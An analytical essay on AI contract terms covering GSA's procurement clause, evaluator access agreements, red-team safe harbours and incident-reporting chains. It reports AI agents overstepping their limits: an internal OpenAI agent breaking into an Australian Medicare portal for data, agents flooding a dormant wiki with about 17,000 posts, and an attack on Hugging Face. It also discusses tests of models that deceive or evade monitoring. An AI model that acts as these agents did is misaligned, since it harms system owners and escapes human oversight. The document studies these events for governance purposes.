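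The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the June flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers usually have no negotiated contract with their models' users, so a contractor has no such contract to add a clause to. PSC did welcome the move away from March's outright ban on foreign AI.

The final clause distinguishes fully open models, whose code and training data are public along with their weights, from open-weight models, whose weights alone are public. Only fully open models and open-source components are exempt from the foreign-control flow-down. GSA's distinction has some logic, since outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering and cannot do so with weights alone. But it fits awkwardly with the new definition of a subcontractor. If a contractor runs a foreign developer's open-weight model on its own servers,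 the developer handles no government data and so does not seem to be a subcontractor, yet the model does not qualify for the exception. Contracting officers will have to work out what the contractor must do in that case.

### Who decides what the government may do with a model?

The March draft also limited suppliers' own restrictions on use. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier did not have to retrain the model, so refusals learned in training could stay, but the supplier could not keep filters it had added afterwards or enforce a usage policy by blocking an account.

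Read literally, the licence would have weakened some of the safety rules that suppliers impose on their customers. For example, Anthropic's usage policy requires human review of triage scores. If no law required that review, a veterans' hospital could have argued that the licence allowed it to skip the review. The licence was a default that the parties to a particular order could agree to change, so a supplier would have needed the agency's consent to restore its own restrictions.

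The draft appeared during a public dispute on the same subject. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the Defense Department had reportedly given Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". The two sides fell out over it, and federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. An agency could thus exclude a supplier for insisting on its own restrictions on use, whatever the terms of the GSA clause.

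The argument for the "any lawful purpose" wording is that legislatures and courts decide what agencies may do, and that a private company should not be able to veto lawful government work. A veto would be especially dangerous in the middle of an operation that depended on the company's model. The argument for suppliers' restrictions is that a lawful use can still be reckless. Where there is little legislation on AI, a contract may be the only thing that prohibits such a use, and the developer usually knows more than the buyer about how its model fails.

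These arguments are strongest for different kinds of restriction. If a developer forbids a use because it considers the model too unreliable, the dispute is factual, and the government's right to test the system could help settle it. Testing won't help if the developer's objection is moral, and the government's case is stronger for that kind of restriction, though the developer, like any company, can still decline to sell.

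In June, GSA issued a new draft that Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as pulling back from the sweeping March licence. PSC also welcomed the narrower licence. The licence's scope matters because the rule on conflicting terms overrides a supplier's usage policy only where the policy conflicts with the clause. Almost every restriction on use would conflict with a licence for any lawful purpose, but under a narrow licence a restriction can stand on matters the clause doesn't address.

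### Whose safety?

Between March and June, GSA changed the clause's title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding "Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The new title is more accurate, because most of the clause protects the government's information. The government owns what it puts into the model and what comes out. At the end of the contract, the supplier must delete that data and anything it derived from the data, including fine-tuned model weights.

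The final clause also protects information about how agencies use AI, if that information would reveal their methods or priorities. This definition of protected information resembles a proposal that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, made at GSA's July listening session.

These protections can make other people less safe. The June draft required technical controls to keep the supplier's staff from viewing government data during normal operations. The Coalition asked whether that would prohibit human review for safety or abuse detection. Such a ban would conflict with Anthropic's reserved right to review what customers send to certain models. The final clause lets hosting, security and support firms access data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A supplier might struggle to show that looking for misuse is necessary to perform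 the contract, since much of the benefit goes to people outside it.

The Coalition also objected to a June rule on feedback, arguing that a supplier that found a defect through government use would be unable to fix it in its commercial product. That overstates the rule, which restricted feedback only if it contained government data and confidential information. But defects often come to light through particular cases, and the evidence of a defect may consist mostly of the agency's own records.

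Incident reporting has a similar limit. Both drafts required notice within 72 hours of an "incident" as federal information security law defines it, which broadly means a threat to data or computer systems. A triage tool that misjudges patients without any security failure would not clearly qualify. The Coalition asked GSA to define AI incidents separately in order to reduce duplicate reports. A separate definition would also have given the government a way to learn about harm that involves no security breach.

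The clause offers more to people affected by government AI than earlier contracts did. A veterans' hospital can test the triage tool, learn about a weakened safeguard and switch the tool off. But patients get no notice and no right to enforce any of this. The warning about chest pain would go to a contracting officer, and the clause does not require the supplier to warn private hospitals that use the same model. Those hospitals benefit only if the government's complaint leads the developer to correct the version that everyone uses.

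### Will it spread?

The clause may reach many federal suppliers quickly. GSA intended the June draft for its government-wide contracts, including the Schedule (Alston & Bird, 2026). It planned to add the final clause to the Schedule in a refresh on 6 November 2026, after a webinar for contractors on 26 October. GSA can also amend existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification, which offers every contract holder the same amendment. This resembles an ISDA protocol, except that GSA is a party to all the contracts it amends.

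Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that those who had commented were mostly relieved but worried about how the clause would work in practice. Their relief is easy to understand after the March draft, and it suggests that much of the bargaining took place through the public comments. Contractors won concessions on neutrality, internal use of AI, background intellectual property and liability. The right to test the system and the seven-day notice stayed largely unchanged, although the Coalition had asked GSA to require only reasonable efforts for the notice.

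Private buyers have started to receive advice to copy the clause. Zava recommends that they use its structure in their next contract renewal, particularly the period for comparing an old model with its successor and the right to test the live system. It advises buyers to ask when the test period begins, run the same cases through both models and check that the supplier's deletion records cover fine-tuned weights as well as uploaded files. Zava also warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power, and gives no example of a private company that has obtained these terms.

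The period for testing a successor model is probably the easiest part to copy, because large developers already publish retirement dates and often run the old and new models side by side. A hospital would find it much harder to get a rule that its clause overrides the supplier's terms. Without that rule, small print elsewhere could take away a right to test that the triage company had granted.

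## Could a common contract term secure evaluation access?

The GSA clause lets the government test an AI product as its users see it. A private hospital with the same right could run old cases through the triage tool before a new version went live. It would learn little about how the developer trained the model or how the model behaved in the developer's own tests, which only someone with access to the developer can find out. "Evaluation access" therefore covers three different rights, and a term written for one won't secure the others.

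| Who tests | Who has to agree | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer, testing the product it bought | The buyer and its supplier | The old and new versions side by side, and permission to keep the results |
| An independent evaluator, testing a model before or during use | The evaluator and the developer | Unreleased versions, the model's unedited reasoning, test records and staff to question |
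| An outside researcher, probing a public service | Nobody negotiates; the researcher accepts the public terms | An account that the company will not close, and a promise not to sue |

### Researchers who test without asking

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help somebody build a weapon has to ask it for that help, and the request looks the same as a real attempt. OpenAI's usage policies ban unsolicited safety testing, so the company can close the researcher's account and end the study.

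Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. The second promise is harder to make because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be studying it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let an outside body such as a university vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. They are sceptical of companies' own access programmes because the company chooses who gets in.

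OpenAI's ban is still in force, and the biggest steps developers have taken since the proposal are agreements with evaluators they chose. This is a pity, because a safe harbour is probably the easiest of the three rights to standardise. A developer can add one to its own terms without negotiating, and if six companies adopted the same one, a researcher comparing their models would have one set of rules to follow.

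A researcher who probes the triage tool also sends requests to the cloud host and the developer through the triage company's account. If the triage company alone promised a safe harbour, the developer could still suspend the triage company.

### From final tests to desks in the building

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed the assessors of its o3 model, including American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. The assessors received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the versions OpenAI was preparing to launch. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, and Apollo investigates whether models deceive the people who train them.

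Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many outside tests still came too late, on the final version shortly before release. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before that, and some of the worst failures could happen during those months. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the Hugging Face site, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, and nobody can learn that by testing the model alone.

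After that incident, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. METR's work with developers shows how much the terms of outside evaluation can vary. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They could decide which non-public facts appeared in the report and could drop out without METR disclosing it. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but did neither.

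A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had better terms. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator can evidently work closely with a developer and still disagree with it in public.

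Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

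A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six staff | Six staff for four months, on whether models could subvert their safeguards | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
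| Redaction | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings first. A delay makes sense for a security hole that somebody could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's tests were inadequate, which is much less useful to an attacker.

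Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on Apollo's pre-approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

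The rule on employees' statements has some merit, since one engineer's informal remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a remark that is true but embarrassing. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Transluce's limit is harder to defend. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will test at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn nothing about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Internal-only use is the stage of development that worries Apollo most.

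### What a reusable term would need

These agreements are negotiated individually. The closest thing to a standard is AEF-1, a set of operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' body. The forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all evaluators, as early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so the standard is useful for disclosure even where the developer has not agreed to all of it.

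In September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, made five broader demands: evaluators who are independent of the company, more than one evaluating organisation, open publication with only time-limited redaction, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of the company's highly privileged staff. OpenAI's pilots do not meet the last demand, and Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

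ISDA's dealers might end up on either side of a default, but evaluators and developers never swap roles. A developer may therefore treat a standard that evaluators wrote much as an owner treats a building contract written by architects. A text that both sides negotiated would probably be adopted more widely.

The draft below combines the better parts of what exists. The time limits are suggestions.

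| Part | Draft wording | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The evaluator may test every version that customers use and every major version that the developer uses internally. It may read the model's unedited reasoning and the developer's own test records. | Transluce's pilot, with more models and tests |
| Timing | Testing opens 30 days before a major release and continues after each update. | The GSA clause's 30-day comparison period |
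| Safe handling | The evaluator works on the developer's equipment, and only named staff see secret material. | OpenAI's on-site devices |
| Publication | The evaluator decides what to write. The developer has 14 days to remove trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The evaluator may say that material is missing and whether it mattered. | METR's review of automated research |
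| Payment | The developer pays for computing. The parties fix any fee in advance, whatever the findings. | AI Evaluator Forum |
| Independence | The evaluator has no stake in the developer and sells it no other significant service. The developer may reject an evaluator's employee only over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. | AI Evaluator Forum and Transluce |
| Remedy | A standing referee decides disputes within five days. If the developer still refuses access, the evaluator may say so publicly, and customers may leave without charge. | FIDIC's dispute boards |

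METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models for its research. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Donors can support a few evaluators, but they could hardly pay for a test of every commercial product. If suppliers pay, evaluators have a reason to please them, even under a fixed fee, because they want to be hired again. A shared fund that assigned evaluators to companies would reduce that problem.

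Goodfire is an example of how unclear a company's independence can be. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its work sounds like a contractor's and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it.

The remedy is the hardest part of the term to write. A hospital can claim its losses if a triage company breaks a promise to it, but an evaluator shut out of a developer's offices has lost almost nothing that a court could measure, so damages would not deter the developer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also points to METR's small staff and its social ties to people at AI companies. METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold counts against the stronger form of this argument, but METR still depends on Anthropic's permission, whereas a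 bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

Publicity and customers' exit rights are weaker than a supervisor's powers, but they would still do a developer some harm. The exit right also needs a matching clause in the customers' own contracts, since the evaluator cannot create it for them.

### The hospital's position

The hospital can ask the triage company for the right to test the tool, and the company can agree as long as the tests do not break the host's or the developer's terms. The hospital would have to test the tool only with realistic patient notes, or get permission before trying to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.

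The hospital cannot make the developer admit an evaluator, and a flow-down clause would fail because the triage company buys on fixed terms. But the hospital could ask the triage company to promise to build only on models whose developer has a current agreement on the common evaluation term, and to pass on the published reports. The triage company can make this promise because it chooses its supplier, and the developer need not sign anything new with either of them. If enough buyers made the same demand, developers without such an agreement would lose business.

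For now, the promise would be hard to keep, because few developers have such agreements and no two agreements are alike. The reports would also be of little use for judging how well a model assesses chest pain. OpenAI's assessors are studying whether models deceive people, evade monitoring or learn undesirable behavior in training. A model could do well on all of these tests and still underrate an older woman's symptoms. The hospital needs the evaluator to examine risks that it could never examine itself, but it also needs its own tests for medical accuracy.

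Those tests need enough cases to reveal a problem. Suppose the old version missed 2 in 100 heart attacks in older women and the new one misses 6 in 100. A hospital that tries both on 50 past cases should expect one miss from the old version and three from the new. But there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the new version misses one or none, and then the hospital would notice nothing wrong. With 500 cases, it should expect 10 misses and 30, a difference that is hard to overlook. Few hospitals have 500 suitable records ready, but twenty hospitals could contribute 25 each and share one evaluator. Common contract wording would help because all twenty would need permission to pool their results.

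### Objections from the suppliers' side

Security is a serious objection. An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them, often with a fraction of their security budget. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes that they got no sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near-misses. The safeguards METR (2026) described in February include six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. Working on the developer's equipment removes much of the remaining risk but makes the evaluator more dependent on that developer.

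The trade secrets objection has already come up in the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused, saying that publishing the missing material could help other developers move faster. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) accepted that as a reason not to publish and asked for a confidential copy instead. This distinction seems right, because a secret can justify keeping a passage from competitors without justifying keeping it from every public body. A common term could therefore name a regulator or government institute that always receives the full text. Developers might reasonably prefer a specialist institute to a committee of politicians.

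Cost matters most to small suppliers. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, the labor alone costs $360,000, six times what the triage company in the earlier example pays its developer in a year. Requiring this of every supplier would drive small firms out of the market or lead them to sign promises they could not keep. The full term should therefore bind only developers of the most capable models. A small integrator could offer a test account, past versions and the logs it controls, which is most of what a buyer needs.

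The tests may also be too shallow to tell anyone much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test.

A contract cannot supply the missing science, and a clause that named particular tests would soon be out of date. It could also let suppliers present a weak test to customers as certification. The draft term avoids some of these problems by specifying what the evaluator may see and publish, and leaving the choice of method to the evaluator. It would still let a developer pick a friendly evaluator and a narrow question, so the published report should list the access that the evaluator asked for and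 did not get. Transluce has already promised to do this in its OpenAI pilot.

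## Could a common contract term make AI incident reporting work?

Even a good evaluation covers a limited time and set of tests, so some faults appear only after hospitals have started to rely on a model. By then, several contracts may separate the firm that notices the fault from the hospital that needs to hear about it. A contract term for passing warnings between them has to settle five questions.

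| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | A breach of the supplier's own security | Any injury linked to the model, any unauthorised entry into a computer system, and any fall in accuracy beyond an agreed figure |
| Who tells whom? | Each firm tells its own customer | The first firm to know tells every affected deployer, and any outsider the fault has harmed |
| When does the clock start? | When the supplier has confirmed the cause | When one of the supplier's staff has good reason to suspect a fault |
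| What goes in the notice? | The fact that an incident occurred | The model version, dates, affected uses and any temporary fix, with updates to follow |
| What protects the sender? | Nothing | The notice is not an admission of fault, and recipients keep security details confidential |

The first question is harder than the table suggests. In September 2026 researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fitted neither category cleanly. A contract could add "large-scale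 automated activity on someone else's site" to its list of reportable incidents, but a list extended this way covers only the kinds of incident that have already happened. The contract probably also needs a general category for unintended behaviour that an affected outsider would reasonably want to know about.

### Nine days or three

Suppose the developer, the cloud host and the triage company have each promised to tell their own customer about a fault within 72 hours of learning of it. The developer's engineers notice the chest pain fault and tell the host three days later, the host tells the triage company on day six, and the hospital hears on day nine, even though every firm has kept its promise. In general, notice can take up to *k* × *T* hours to pass through *k* firms that each have *T* hours, so one more reseller could add three days.

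| Term | Latest time the hospital hears |
|---|---|
| Each firm has 72 hours to tell its customer | 9 days |
| The first firm has 72 hours, and each later firm has 24 hours to forward the notice | 5 days |
| The first firm to know tells every deployer within 72 hours | 3 days |

Suppose 400 hospitals use the tool and together see 200 heart attacks in older women each day. If the update raises misses from 2 to 6 per 100, as in the earlier example, it causes 8 extra misses a day. That is 72 over nine days and 24 over three, though nurses would catch some of them. If the developer took a week to notice the fault, another 56 would already have happened, and no notice deadline would have prevented them.

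The fastest term works only if the developer knows which hospitals use its model, and it usually does not. The triage company also has a reason to keep its customer list private, since the developer might sell to the hospitals itself. A neutral registry could solve both problems. Each integrator would register an emergency contact and the model version in use for every deployer, and the developer would send one message for the registry to pass on.

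The hospital would still need to hear from the triage company. The developer knows that the model underrates chest pain, but the triage company may have added a rule that corrects for this or an instruction that makes it worse. The developer's message should therefore alert the hospital to the problem, and the triage company should follow up by explaining how it affects the tool.

### Breach notices in data protection law

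European firms have had to pass breach notices along a chain since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. In the example, the hospital is the controller. It must report a breach of personal data to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The triage company is a processor and must notify the hospital "without undue delay". The two must have a written contract, and the triage company must impose the same data protection duties on any firm it passes the data to. If one of those firms fails to meet those duties, the triage company is liable to the hospital.

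The law sets no fixed number of hours for processors to report a breach, and European regulators treat a controller as aware only once its processor has told it. The hospital's 72 hours therefore start when the last message in the chain arrives, however long the earlier ones took. Customers with enough bargaining power often negotiate a limit, such as 24 or 48 hours. The European Commission's 2021 template for these contracts keeps "without undue delay", but it lets the processor send what it knows first and the rest later. An AI term should also allow reporting in stages, because firms will report late if they have to explain a fault first.

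Firms accept these duties because a controller cannot lawfully use a processor that refuses to sign the contract. The triage company has no similar law to rely on when it asks a developer to report medical faults. The existing duties don't cover a model that underrates chest pain, because that fault doesn't lose or expose anyone's data.

### Defence contractors report directly

The US Defense Department's contract clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting protected defence information to report it to the department within 72 hours. The contractor must also include the clause in any subcontract that involves such information. The subcontractor then reports directly to the department and gives the firm above it only the report's number. An intrusion three tiers down therefore reaches the government within 72 hours of its discovery. If each firm instead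 had 72 hours to report to the next one up, the report could take nine days.

The firms in between learn that a report exists without seeing its contents, which helps when a subcontractor also competes with the company above it. The department's rules add that a reported incident is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security. However, Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* notes that the clause is not included in purchases of only off-the-shelf commercial items. An AI term with the same exemption could miss much of the market, because developers sell the same model to everyone.

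The clause also requires contractors to meet a set of security standards, and for years the department mostly relied on their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. That finding is about security, and unreported break-ins are hard to count. But a firm with weak controls is less likely to detect an intrusion, so the 72-hour reporting period may never begin.

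The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check contractors' claims. From November 2026, many contractors would have needed certification from an outside assessor (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). But in May there were only around 100 assessors, when experts thought the programme needed thousands (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*).

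The department suspended this second phase in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported that government researchers expected the policy to drive many companies out of defence work and cost small businesses more than $7 billion. Under the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contracting officers must remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts, but 252.204-7012 and its reporting duty remain. Contractors can still assess themselves, and the government does some checks itself.

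The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half of respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Their support is unsurprising, since many of them would have had to pay for certification. By late October, the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

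In defence cybersecurity, the contractual duty to report incidents lasted because it cost little, while outside checking stalled over cost and a shortage of assessors. AI has even fewer qualified evaluators, so a common AI term that required every integrator to hold an outside certificate would probably stall too. Spot checks by large buyers would cost less. A buyer could, for instance, pick a known fault and ask each supplier for records showing when it learned of the fault and whom it told.

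### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent turned to the website after failing to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

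| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date, after reviewing "billions" of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
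| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

A 72-hour duty that started when OpenAI knew would have produced a notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than the real one. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. Adding a duty to search agents' records for unauthorised access within, say, two weeks of each run would have brought the notice forward to 6 July. Searching billions of runs is a large job, but OpenAI eventually did it, and it could start with the runs in which agents used the open internet.

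The email explained how the model got in and which files it reached, and reported no evidence that it had seen patients' records. But it called the intrusion a "security vulnerability" and sat for almost 36 hours at an address for tips from the public. OpenAI prefers security email addresses of this kind, according to its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*. They suit a researcher who has found a weakness in someone's software, but the victim of a break-in needs a message that reaches a named person and is clearly marked as reporting an intrusion.

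Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI that covered the portal, and no customer's contract applied because the agent was doing internal work. The portal's terms of use could have required the operators of automated visitors to report faults, but a court would be unlikely to find that an agent had agreed to those terms by breaking in.

OpenAI's computing suppliers had more influence over the company. A firm that rents out computers could require its customers to notify the owner of any system that a program running on those computers enters without permission. This would be a new requirement, since CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI covers only incidents that affect CoreWeave. The system's owner could enforce it only if the contract expressly gave them that right.

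A government can also require reporting as a customer. Any Australian ministry that buys OpenAI's services could make the company promise to report intrusions into any Australian public system, even if the ministry's own work was not involved. That promise would have covered Medicare, but it would not help a private victim such as the owner of the German wiki.

A deed poll, a formal promise that one party signs alone, would reach more people. Australian law lets the people it is meant to benefit enforce it. Several developers could sign the same deed, much as firms sign an ISDA protocol, and promise to notify any outsider their agents harm. The deed would need to set a fixed payment for each day of delay, since Services Australia would struggle to prove what 26 days had cost it. Its main weakness is that signing would be voluntary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*,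 published six days after the email, is a voluntary policy and gives outsiders no right to enforce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). A company may find it easier to support a law than to sign a deed, because the law also binds its competitors. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027. It would create a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A law like this is better than a contract term for victims who have no contract.

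### Working alongside statutory duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if they establish a likely link to the system. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete first report.

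These duties depend on the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU postponed in June 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for others, mainly AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mostly bought the EU time. The triage tool may also be a medical device. Device law already requires reports of serious injuries, and for devices the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

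Article 73 also does not require the developer to tell the triage company about a fault that has appeared at another customer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but those reports go to officials rather than customers. A contract term could require the developer to send its customers a version of the report at the same time. It could also cover near misses, such as a heart attack that the tool underrated but a nurse caught. The Act generally doesn't count these as serious incidents because its definition requires actual harm.

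A well-written term would also reduce paperwork if it required the same facts as the statutory form, because the triage company could reuse the contractual notice. The confidentiality clause needs an exception for reports to authorities and affected people, or a supplier could argue that its customer broke the contract by reporting a fault. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, sets its own deadlines of 15 days for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours where life is at imminent risk. Firms that sell in several places would prefer one notice that satisfied the strictest rule.

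In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could reveal a fault that several models share, but the information goes to rival developers, not to customers such as hospitals. It would be better to start a developer's reporting clock when it reproduces the fault in its own model, with a short deadline for trying, than when it receives another developer's warning. A customer might want the clock to start at the warning, but that would give the developer a reason not to receive warnings.

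### Too many notices, and too few

A broad duty with a short deadline produces many notices that nobody needs. In September 2018, a few months after GDPR took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, said his office was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches. Roughly a third of callers decided, after talking to an officer, that they did not need to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting reports to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Crossrail's early warnings drew similar complaints.

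A hospital that uses 30 AI tools would get 180 notices a month if three firms behind each tool sent two each. It could merge duplicates if the term gave each fault a shared reference number, as the Defense Department does with its reports. The term could also separate urgent notices from a monthly summary. Fixed triggers for urgent notices are safer than GSA's limit to material violations, because the supplier judges for itself what is material. An injury, an unauthorised entry or a fall in accuracy beyond an agreed figure would require an urgent notice whatever the supplier thought.

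Fear of liability, however, discourages reporting, and probably matters more, because a firm that reports nothing may never be found out. It can also lead a firm to discourage its own staff from speaking up. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters story in which unnamed OpenAI employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A contract between companies could require each to promise its staff that they can report an incident without punishment, but the staff would need their own right to enforce that promise.

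Companies can agree that a notice is not an admission of fault, and that neither will use it alone to prove a breach. That protects the developer from the triage company but not from the patient, who did not sign the contract. This limit seems right, since an injured patient should not lose evidence because of a deal between two companies. But it means the wording cannot remove the developer's main legal worry.

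A financial penalty for silence could outweigh that worry. The contract could keep the ordinary cap on liability for a developer that gives notice on time, and remove it for a late developer's losses after the deadline. In the chest pain example, a developer that gave notice on day three would stay within its cap. One that waited until day 30 would be fully liable for losses from the 216 extra misses over those 27 days, at 8 a day. The NEC form works similarly, since a contractor that fails to warn bears the extra cost its silence caused. Developers would resist the change, though they already accept uncapped liability for copyright claims. They would also have a new reason to argue about when they first suspected the fault, so the term should require them to keep dated records of complaints and test results and show them to the referee in any dispute.

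## Could common AI terms make weak safety provisions hard to replace?

Developers would resist the reporting duties that a hospital wants, and they write most of the terms that small customers sign. The worry with any common AI contract is that the firms with the most money at stake will draft it and lawyers will start to call it "market standard". Buyers who want stricter terms would have to justify an exception, so they would stop asking. Courts would then treat the text as proof of what a careful firm does, and insurers would base their policies on it. By that stage, network benefits would keep the text in place, as they did the pari passu clause, even if most users would prefer stricter terms.

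### Whether buyers give up

Much of the weak wording is older than the products it now covers. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, explains that AI contracts mostly copy those for online software subscriptions. Those terms suit AI agents less well than they suited software that left every important decision to a person.

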